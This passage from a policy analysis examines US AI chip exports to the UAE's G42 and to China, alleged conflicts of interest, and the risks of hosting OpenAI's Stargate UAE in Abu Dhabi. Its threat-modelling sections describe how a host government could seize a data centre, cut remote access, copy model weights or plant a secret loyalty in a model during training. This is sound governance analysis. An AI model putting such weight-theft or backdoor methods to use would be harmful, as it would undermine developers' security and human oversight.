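A licence lets the government attach conditions to a sale, as it did for G42 in November 2025. The text of the July rule sets no comparable security or reporting conditions for chips that G42 buys without a licence. It requires every end user to be on the approved list but does not mention customers who rent computing time over the internet, one of the ways critics feared China would get access. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some commentary on the rule inaccurate and says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Whether it does will depend on the 2025 framework, the monitoring system, and G42's wish to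 have its approval renewed.

The approval of government agencies has received less attention than that of G42, but it may matter more for catastrophic risk. The UAE's armed forces can now import advanced chips without a licence, and this permission has no expiry date. The rule also lifts restrictions on American support for the country's drone programmes. Amodei worried that host countries might seize a foreign company's data centre. An army with its own chips has less need to do that. It would still need a capable model, but it could use one whose weights are public.

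### What "become U.S. companies" means

The introduction to the rule says that G42 and Core42 must apply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding text ends their approval on that date unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise, and it doesn't mention their becoming U.S. companies. They could therefore also keep their access by persuading the department to renew it.

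EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (November 2026) reported that American export control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American owner. A compromise would be to put its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board.

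G42 began to explore a sale soon after the rule appeared. *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, cites a July report by the Wall Street Journal that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. In September, Bloomberg's sources described exploratory talks about an American majority owner or a new company in the United States. By early November, neither G42 nor the Commerce Department had announced a plan, and G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all requirements.

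If G42 merely incorporated in Delaware, American authorities would have a stronger legal claim over the company, but Tahnoon could still chair it and Abu Dhabi could still own it. A majority sale could change who appoints the managers. Neither would move the data centres out of Abu Dhabi, so the UAE could still send police into them, whoever owned G42.

Becoming American would also damage part of G42's business. G42 sells what it calls sovereign AI. It promises governments in the Middle East and Africa that they will keep legal and political control over whatever they run on its machines. American law lets investigators with a warrant demand data from an American company wherever the data are stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's promise to its customers.

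American ownership would probably make a refusal less likely, but it would not give G42 a permanent right to chips. The eight American companies owe their approval to the same list, which the Commerce Department can change without the public consultation that most American regulations require. TNW's argument that ownership attracts G42 because it would never need renewing therefore overstates the security ownership offers.

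### Who gained leverage

The United States gained leverage over G42. Clayton and colleagues warn that strong threats are hard to observe, but some of G42's responses to American pressure are public. It promised to drop Huawei, agreed to let American officials monitor its data centres, and then discussed giving up majority ownership. Not all of this was a response to threats, since G42 also received $1.5bn and access to Microsoft's technology.

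Dropping Huawei reduced the risk that technology would leak to China. It also removed an alternative supplier, so a break with the United States would now harm G42 more. G42's plans make it even more dependent on the United States, because the first deliveries were to supply 200 megawatts of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and most of the project depends on chips that G42 doesn't yet have.

The expiry date helps the United States in the same way that yearly payments help the investor in the hypothetical funding round, because G42 has to ask again for more chips. But G42 keeps the chips it has already received. The expiry date, 6 April 2027, is 270 days after the start of the rule. At the 100,000 chips a year foreseen in 2025, G42 would receive about 74,000 in that time. The rule doesn't limit the number of chips, so the deadline gives G42 a reason to order as many as Nvidia will sell and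 G42 can power.

If Washington then refused to renew the approval, those chips would keep working, and the text of the rule provides no way to recover them or switch them off. The refusal would hurt more each year as the chips aged and American competitors bought better ones. The threat of refusal is therefore useful in slow disputes over ownership or security rules, but much less useful against a government that intends to use its existing chips for something dangerous within months.

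A cut-off would also hurt the US government. The UAE hosts American military bases, which have become more important since the war with Iran began, and it has pledged $1.4tn of investment in the United States. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own parts of G42, so both have a reason to lobby to keep it supplied, and both have influence in Washington. An American stake in a foreign company can therefore restrain the US government as well as the company.

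EnterpriseAM also counts the UAE's investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as leverage, because AI shares are holding up the American stock market. This argument is weaker than the military one, since a sudden sale of those shares would probably do only temporary damage. Losing a base during a war would be much harder to recover from.

EnterpriseAM offers three explanations for the expiry date. It may be a safeguard in case chips reach China, leverage in wider economic talks, or a step towards a US government shareholding like the one in Intel. The date would work best as a safeguard if the Commerce Department published the security standards that G42 must meet by April. If renewal depends on investment pledges or shares instead, G42 could secure it without making its data centres any safer.

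### The president's family business

Leverage over a regulator could be more useful than leverage over any single company, because the regulator decides who gets the chips. Critics accuse the UAE of seeking leverage over the regulator through World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump co-owns and his sons run.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Aryam Investment 1, a vehicle backed by Tahnoon, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500m. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025. Of the first $250m, $187m went to Trump family entities and $31m to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Two G42 executives, including Xiao, joined World Liberty's five-member board. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'*,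 Aryam got no share of future token sales, the company's only source of revenue at the time.

Another deal gave World Liberty a continuing income. In 2025, MGX used $2bn of World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, to invest in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer earns interest on the dollars backing it for as long as holders keep the tokens. The Senate Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would yield $80m a year, of which about $30m would go to the Trump family.

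The Democrats list ten government actions that benefited the UAE, including the chip agreement of May 2025 and the approval that November. Some of the ten are poor evidence of a favour. The repeal of a Biden-era rule on chip exports also helped many other countries, and CFIUS cleared G42's investment in Cerebras after G42 had given up the voting rights. The July rule appeared after the staff report. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

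World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the share sale and called any claim linking it to chip policy "100% false", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence*. The White House says that a trust managed by Trump's children holds his assets and that there is no conflict of interest. A person familiar with Tahnoon's investment said that nobody had discussed it with the president and that no G42 money went into it. Trump told CBS in November that he knew nothing about World Liberty's foreign investors. Asked whether such investors might think they were buying influence, he said he didn't know.

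There is no public evidence of a bargain, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* acknowledges that the staff report did not establish one. The chip policy also has other explanations. Helberg told Congress that the administration wants to export AI chips, and in November 2025 it approved as many for Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN as for G42. The UAE's help in the war with Iran could plausibly explain the July rule, but it does not explain why the department promised favourable treatment to MGX by name.

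Even a small financial threat or favour could change national policy, because its target weighs its own gains and losses. Losing $30m a year would barely affect Trump, whose disclosure for 2025 shows more than $1.4bn in proceeds from cryptocurrency, and Aryam cannot simply ask for its $500m back. But if chip exports damage national security, the public bears nearly all of the harm, while the family receives all of the income. In the earlier inequality, *C* may therefore be almost zero for an official with a private interest, and then even a small *L* is enough. Gratitude, or hope of further business, could have the same effect without any threat, which is why conflict-of-interest rules apply without proof of a bargain.

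Courts and Congress may produce better evidence. In October 2026, a shareholder of Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* reports that he alleges the two Emirati deals broke the constitutional ban on certain payments from foreign states. Circle says it did not authorise the suit. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and can issue subpoenas from January, so they could question officials about the July rule before G42's approval expires in April.

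## Data centres under a host government: Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, G42's largest project, will still be in Abu Dhabi whoever owns G42 in April 2027. An Emirati state-linked company is paying for the data centre, and OpenAI, an American developer, plans to use it. The project gives the UAE's government more direct power over a frontier developer than any shareholding described so far, though it is currently small enough that OpenAI could manage without it.

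### The campus at the end of 2026

Press reports often confuse the project's three nested parts. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for five gigawatts of data centres. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster within that plan. Its first phase, the only part close to completion, consists of two 100-megawatt buildings.

G42 is funding the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Khazna Data Centers, an Emirati company, is building the data centre. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres using satellite pictures and company documents, thinks G42 will probably own the chips (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*).

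Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said in August that both buildings had walls and roofs and that workers were installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He expected to hand them over to customers before the end of the year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* later described the first phase as almost finished. But on 23 November, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no working capacity. It projected a December opening, but the latest satellite image it used for that projection was a year old.

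Reports also differ on the cost. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reports that the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the five-gigawatt project would cost more than $30bn. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gives $30bn as the cost of the first gigawatt alone, which is much more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt will cost $37.9bn, and at that rate the whole campus would cost about $190bn.

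### How many chips that is

SpaceX's listing documents describe a cluster of 110,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that draws 220 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, so 200 megawatts would run 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's own estimates for the same site also include other computing equipment and are about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 90,000 chips.

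Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia model.

| Site | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase (expected December 2026) | 200 MW | 253,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (November 2026) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (November 2026) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate UAE, complete (expected early 2028) | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 |

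SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's latest count. In August, Epoch AI estimated its power capacity at 946 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The first phase will have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2 and use little more than 1% of the 15.7 gigawatts that Epoch AI counts across 99 sites. Yet it would have been the largest AI data centre in the spring of 2025, when the record was 200,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the trend holds, the largest site in early 2028 will have between five and six million H100 equivalents, and a finished Stargate UAE will have more than a third of that. If Stargate UAE then stopped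 growing, its size relative to the largest site would halve every seven months. The UAE therefore has to keep building and receiving chips to hold its position.

OpenAI also uses the Abilene site, which has four times the computing power of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI had only these two sites, losing Abu Dhabi would remove a fifth of its computing power. It has other data centres, so the actual share is smaller. Amodei's warning about host countries concerned very large data centres, and it applies much better to the finished cluster than to the two buildings in the first phase.

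### What the host could do, and how fast

Disputes between governments and foreign investors used to be mostly about mines and oil fields. A company would spend heavily on a site it could not move, and the host government would then demand better terms. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal is out of date as soon as the company has spent the money.

G42 is paying for most of Stargate UAE. If OpenAI leaves, G42 will have to find another tenant for the buildings and chips, which Epoch AI estimates cost $7.6bn for the first phase. Spread over five years, that is about $4m for every day they stand idle. This gives OpenAI some bargaining power, especially while most of the gigawatt is still unbuilt.

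The same arrangement leaves very little foreign property to expropriate. If G42 owns the building and the chips, OpenAI has only a contract to use them. OpenAI could claim compensation if the UAE broke that contract, but it would have no machines to recover, and a claim of this size could take years.

The table sets out six things the government could do, from the easiest to the hardest. The times are rough estimates.

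| Action | Takes effect in | Main reply | Reply works in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes or delay permits | months | build the next phase elsewhere | one to two years |
| Cut the power | minutes to hours | send users' requests to other sites | minutes to days |
| Demand data | days to weeks | keep sensitive data abroad | only if done beforehand |
| Seize the building | hours | erase the weights and lock the software | minutes, with some warning |
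| Run the seized chips | weeks to months | stop spare parts and new chips | years |
| Copy the weights | minutes to months | keep the best weights elsewhere | only if done beforehand |

**Taxes and delays.** The government could raise the electricity price or delay a permit with little loss to itself, and it could deny any political motive. OpenAI would be very unlikely to abandon the site in response, but it could decline to expand. The planned 800 megawatts beyond the first phase are worth far more to G42 than a higher price for the first 200.

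**Power.** The government could cut the site's electricity for a day and then restore it, which makes this threat easier to believe than seizure. Batteries and generators would delay the effect by hours at most. OpenAI could move its users' requests to other data centres if those had room. A cut would also hurt the UAE, since the site is meant to serve its own ministries and companies. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's present demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The government might therefore cut power for non-political reasons, if a shortage one day forced it to choose between the campus and other users.

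**Data.** The UAE can order anyone on its territory to hand over information. Encryption protects stored files if the keys are kept abroad, but a chip has to decrypt a user's request to answer it, so whoever fully controls the machine could read the request. The danger is mostly surveillance of people whose requests are processed there. OpenAI could reduce it by processing sensitive customers' requests in other countries.

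If the UAE decided to seize the site, police could occupy it within hours. OpenAI and Oracle would try to erase the weights and lock the software from abroad, but they would need a working connection. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the UAE's government, said in November that data centres should be secured as "sovereign assets", with protection reaching every supplier that has remote access (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power* (2026)). This is sensible, because hackers often get in through suppliers. But a state that supervises remote access could also cut it off just before a seizure, so that the companies could not erase the weights from abroad.

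An operator can lock its own software, but it cannot disable the chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that would stop working without regular permission. This would make seizure much less useful, but manufacturers would have to build the feature in before shipping the chips, so it would not help with those already in Abu Dhabi.

The American government could do more than either company. Within days it could stop all chip exports to the UAE and freeze Emirati assets in the United States, including MGX's data centres and its shares in AI developers. MGX's paper profit on Anthropic alone is more than twice what the first phase costs. A government that cared about money would not give up those assets for the chips, but one that expected the chips to decide a war or keep it in power might do so.

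To run the chips, the new owners would have to wipe the machines, reinstall the system software, get the network working and load a model. The UAE has more of these skills than most host countries. Cabral names two language models from Abu Dhabi, Core42's Jais and MBZUAI's K2 Think, and Khazna already runs other data centres. If the operators had erased OpenAI's models, the government could use one of its own or one whose weights are public.

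A ban on spare parts would work slowly. Meta recorded roughly 200 faults in 16,384 Nvidia chips and their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model in 2024. At that rate, about 8% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Even if every fault permanently ruined a chip, a host without spare parts would still have more than three-quarters of its chips working after three years, though they would be far behind the newest ones by then.

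The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them out in about 13 minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take nine days, and somebody would have a fair chance of noticing.

Such limits do nothing to stop a person who can open the server. The weights may be encrypted on disk, but they must be in usable form on the chips while the model runs. In 2025, academic researchers used a probe that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from areas of Intel and AMD processors designed to hide data even from the machine's owner. Guards, cameras and sealed racks make such an attack harder for a dishonest technician, but they would hardly stop the government whose police protect the site. That government would also gain more from a secret copy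 than from a public seizure, because nobody would retaliate.

### Why it matters what the chips are doing

A training site and an inference site may contain the same chips, but the host gains different things from each.

Developers save a training run at regular intervals. If OpenAI kept copies outside the UAE, a power cut would destroy only a few hours of work. Finding another cluster to continue the run would be harder, because a large run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips and few places have that many free. The next model could then be months late. Inference is easier to move because each request is small and independent. OpenAI could spread requests over many sites, or slow its service slightly for everyone.

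Theft is worse at a training site than at an inference site, because the thief could get an unreleased model, along with the code and data that produced it, and would learn how to make the next one. An inference site usually holds only a finished model. A host with access to a training run might also try to plant the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, which would affect every later user of the model. Tampering at an inference site would affect only the answers that come from that site.

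The first phase appears to be mainly for inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced AI models, according to Reuters. The Decoder also mentions fast service for users in Africa and India. To provide the access Ellison described, OpenAI must either put the weights of its most advanced models in Abu Dhabi or forward users' requests to another country.

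A government that seized an inference site could also try to use it to train models. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have about 100,000 chips in two neighbouring buildings. Rules about what a developer keeps on the site protect the developer's secrets but do not limit what someone else could later do with the hardware.

### Iran's attacks

No host government is known to have tried any of this with a frontier developer's chips, but a neighbouring state has attacked data centres in the Gulf. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian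 drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon declined to comment on a claim that it ran military work in Bahrain. The customers known to have been affected were civilian, including three large Emirati banks, payment firms and the delivery service Careem, which all reported disruption.

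Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. This works well against a fire, but AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other. Their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders on the ground. The drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones on the first day. Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went offline completely.

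In September, Amazon admitted it could not recover the data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon promised Bahrain's customers another update in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them, and AP reported no wider disruption to Amazon's services. A company with data centres on several continents can therefore survive the loss of a region. The region itself may take a year or more to recover from strikes like these, whereas a host government that cuts the power can restore it the next morning.

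Iran may attack Stargate UAE next. In April, its armed forces published a video that named the data centre as a potential target and included a map, which two people familiar with the matter told Reuters was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. OpenAI could lose the data centre even if it were on excellent terms with Abu Dhabi. It also could not prevent an attack by giving in to a demand, because Iran's quarrel is with Washington.

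According to six people who spoke to Reuters, UAE officials are revising the plan for a single campus of 26 square kilometres, and will probably spread the later phases over several sites. They are considering underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

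These changes would protect OpenAI's customers, but they would also protect the UAE's government if it ever misused the site. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage or bombing, which would be much weaker against chips inside a mountain, behind air defences. The probability that nobody intervenes successfully, *n*, would therefore rise. Dispersal partly offsets this, because several smaller sites are less convenient than one big campus for a very large training run, although they work well for inference.

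The attacks may also strengthen the UAE's position in Washington, because an American developer that depends on Abu Dhabi has a reason to ask its own government to defend the UAE. The US military bases there already give Washington a reason to do so, and 200 megawatts of data centre capacity adds little to it. Several gigawatts could become a serious consideration in whether the United States goes to war.

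### When the host is also an investor and a customer

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, and G42 is building its data centre. In November 2026 the UAE also became a bigger customer. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42, and plans to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and sales (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI signed other agreements with the emirate's government and investment institutions at about the same time. Funds from the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a new OpenAI funding round of $20bn to $30bn (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

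There is no public evidence that the contracts depended on the funding, but the timing shows how hard it would be to separate the relationships in a dispute. If Abu Dhabi closed the first phase and stayed out of the funding round, OpenAI would have to replace capacity worth $7.6bn, between a quarter and two-fifths of what it hopes to raise, just as it lost one group of investors. Other investors might also hesitate, because they would wonder why the company's host had turned against it. The finished cluster would cost $37.9bn to replace, more than the entire round. OpenAI could spread the cost over years by renting capacity instead, but only if enough were available.

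Today OpenAI would probably survive all three losses without much trouble, because it raised $122bn in March and the Abu Dhabi site has not opened. The combination becomes dangerous if the cluster grows to its full size while OpenAI is still losing money and needs large private rounds.

The roles also restrain the UAE. Damaging OpenAI would reduce the value of MGX's shares and leave G42 with empty buildings. ADNOC would risk losing a system it used to plan drilling. As ADNOC comes to rely on the platform, OpenAI gains the ability to threaten to withdraw it, although Abu Dhabi's home-grown models would limit the harm. Whether these losses would deter the government depends on who decides. The managers of MGX, G42 and ADNOC would each see the damage to their own organisation, but the ruler can accept losses in all three for a political purpose.

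Saudi Arabia has begun to combine the same roles in its dealings with xAI, in which HUMAIN has invested. In November 2025 the two companies announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and for widespread use of xAI's model, Grok, in the country. The site would be two-fifths the size of Colossus 2 and still needs American chips. The approval HUMAIN received that month covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, which would use only about 80 megawatts.

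Saudi Arabia would have less leverage over xAI than the UAE could gain over OpenAI. Both xAI and HUMAIN, its Saudi partner, could walk away, so neither can demand much of the other. Since its merger with SpaceX, xAI has had little need for Gulf money, and it has a lot of capacity at home. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI, so the company could eventually take back chips it now rents out. HUMAIN also has plans with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon that add up to 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Decoder.

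### The case for building there

Supporters say the Gulf can provide electricity, build data centres quickly and pay for them. The electricity matters most if American developers have chips they lack the power to run, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi then adds to the capacity they can use. If chips are scarcer than electricity, every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that an American site could have used, and the deal only moves computing power into another government's reach. Both shortages occur, in different places and months, so whether the deal adds capacity may change from one shipment to the next. The campus will also require new power stations, since it needs as much electricity as a quarter of the country's present demand.

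The evidence on speed is mixed. Construction in the Gulf may be faster than at a typical American site, but it has not beaten the fastest. Jasmin, who works for the builder, told Khaleej Times that in almost 30 years in the industry he had never seen a project of this size move so fast, and that the war had not delayed it. On Epoch AI's dates, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will have taken about 18 months from when the land was cleared. Colossus 2 reached 239 megawatts in under eight months, though it had an existing building next door and gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Another data centre in the UAE, at Ajman, is more than a year late.

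The argument about capital is stronger. G42 pays for the buildings and probably the chips, so OpenAI gets capacity that would otherwise require billions of dollars up front. If the UAE's promised spending in the United States builds data centres that nobody would have built otherwise, the deal adds computing power under American jurisdiction as well as under the UAE's. The deal also leaves the UAE with more property that Washington could freeze.

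The strategic argument is that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that it is better for them to use American chips than Chinese ones. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American technology. If it had filled the same buildings with Huawei chips, the United States could not cut off spare parts or send its own companies to run the machines. Iran's attacks give the UAE another reason to stay close to the United States, which helps defend it.

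This is a good reason to sell the UAE some chips, but it doesn't settle how many, because each new phase adds to the chips the UAE would keep after a break and makes OpenAI more dependent on them. It also isn't a reason to put the weights of the most advanced models in Abu Dhabi, since the UAE could use those models on servers abroad. Remote access would be slightly slower and would leave the UAE's ministries more exposed to a decision in Washington, which is what a government buying sovereign AI wants to avoid.

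## Chip sales to China: capability without a shareholding

China has no deal like Stargate UAE with an American developer and owns no significant share of Anthropic, OpenAI or their main American rivals, so it has very little to withdraw from them. Amodei still ranks the Chinese government first among the actors he fears, because China has capable AI developers of its own. Those developers are short of advanced chips. Selling them chips adds to the Chinese state's capability without giving it leverage over any American company, so reviewers who looked only for leverage would miss the danger.

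### From the H20 to the H200

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia has responded by designing weaker chips that stay within the rules. One of these, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better at inference than the H100. It estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5m H20s before the Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025.

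The administration reversed the ban that summer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In September, China banned its companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025).

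In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, put this into effect in January. Officials used to refuse such applications by default, and now they judge each one separately. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders and that the buyer screens remote users. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects its 25% as a tariff when they enter.

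The rule also limits sales of each product in China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had bought 2m H200s, China could buy up to 1m. The limit therefore depends on American sales rather than on how much the chips would add to China's computing power.

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

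By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

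On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4bn of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang, the leading advocate of these sales, had resigned the week before, after reports that he had affairs, including one with a woman whom the US was investigating for possibly helping Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Beijing denies trying to spy on him.

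The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. CNA's prices imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4bn would buy about 65,000 chips, while a stockpile of 600,000 would cost more than $22bn. Either the stockpile is much smaller than the two sources believe, or Nvidia's figure for the quarter excludes most of it. If Chinese buyers already own the chips, Beijing could let them in without Nvidia shipping any more.

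### What a shipment adds

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers can use about 2.8m H100 equivalents of computing power, with a 90% chance that the total is between 1.8m and 4.8m. About 0.9m comes from Chinese-made chips and 1m from chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Legal imports and smuggling each supply a little under 0.5m. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power China's models would need, is nearly the same.

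Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's share is higher, at about an eighth, partly because it counts rented chips.

An H200 counts as roughly one H100 equivalent. ChinaTalk's total leaves out H200 orders, so they can be added to it directly. The table also compares each shipment with Huawei's output for 2026. Epoch AI puts that output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's at 23m. The last column shows the ratio of what Nvidia has left for other buyers to Huawei's output plus the shipment, assuming the H200s come out of Nvidia's total. With no sales, the ratio would be 26.

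| H200s delivered | Addition to China's 2.8m | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Nvidia's remaining output ÷ China's new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 (about one quarter's licensed sales) | 2% | 7% | 24 |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported ceiling) | 7% | 23% | 21 |
| 600,000 (the reported stockpile) | 21% | 68% | 15 |
| 2m (a year of unrestricted sales) | 71% | 227% | 7 |

The 2m figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie argues that the difference between a few hundred thousand H200s and several million matters more than the decision to sell any. The table supports this. On the same measure, Nvidia produces the equivalent of 600,000 H200s in less than ten days, while Huawei needs about eight months.

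The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports or smuggling, America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut this lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The low end depends on very high Chinese demand and on how well developers can use the newer chips' faster, less precise arithmetic.

A company that received 10,000 H200s has less than 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. The whole stockpile would have about two-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity and more than twice that of Stargate UAE's first phase. But Beijing appears to be spreading the chips among several companies, which makes a single very large training run harder.

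H100 equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory or software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than this measure suggests because their software is less mature, so an H200 is probably more useful to a Chinese developer than its share in the table implies. Large orders of weaker chips can also provide a lot of computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3m of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules. If each were as fast as an H20, which is only a guess, together they would add 450,000 H100 equivalents, seven times as much as a quarter of licensed H200 sales.

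### How much of China's lag chips explain

Most public comparisons put the best Chinese models between a few months and about a year behind the best American ones, depending on the test. China's chip shortage could explain a longer delay. By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has about six times as much computing power as China. If the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, a developer with a sixth of the leader's resources would reach the leader's present scale one and a half to two and a half years later.

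This calculation assumes that compute alone determines how fast models improve, and that the best developer on each side has the same share of its side's chips. Chinese developers seem to have made up some of the difference in other ways. They can use published research, train on American models' answers and concentrate their chips on fewer projects. More chips would therefore help them, but the gap in models would not shrink in proportion to the gap in hardware.

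A chip shortage also limits work that model comparisons do not measure. Carnegie notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, so a developer with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. It can also serve fewer customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Lower prices may account for part of the difference.

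### The case for selling

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that the American ban served Beijing's main goal, supporting Chinese chip makers, by sending them customers. On this view, whenever a Chinese company buys an H200, Huawei loses a sale and the experience that comes with it. Chinese programmers also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching later more expensive, and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply.

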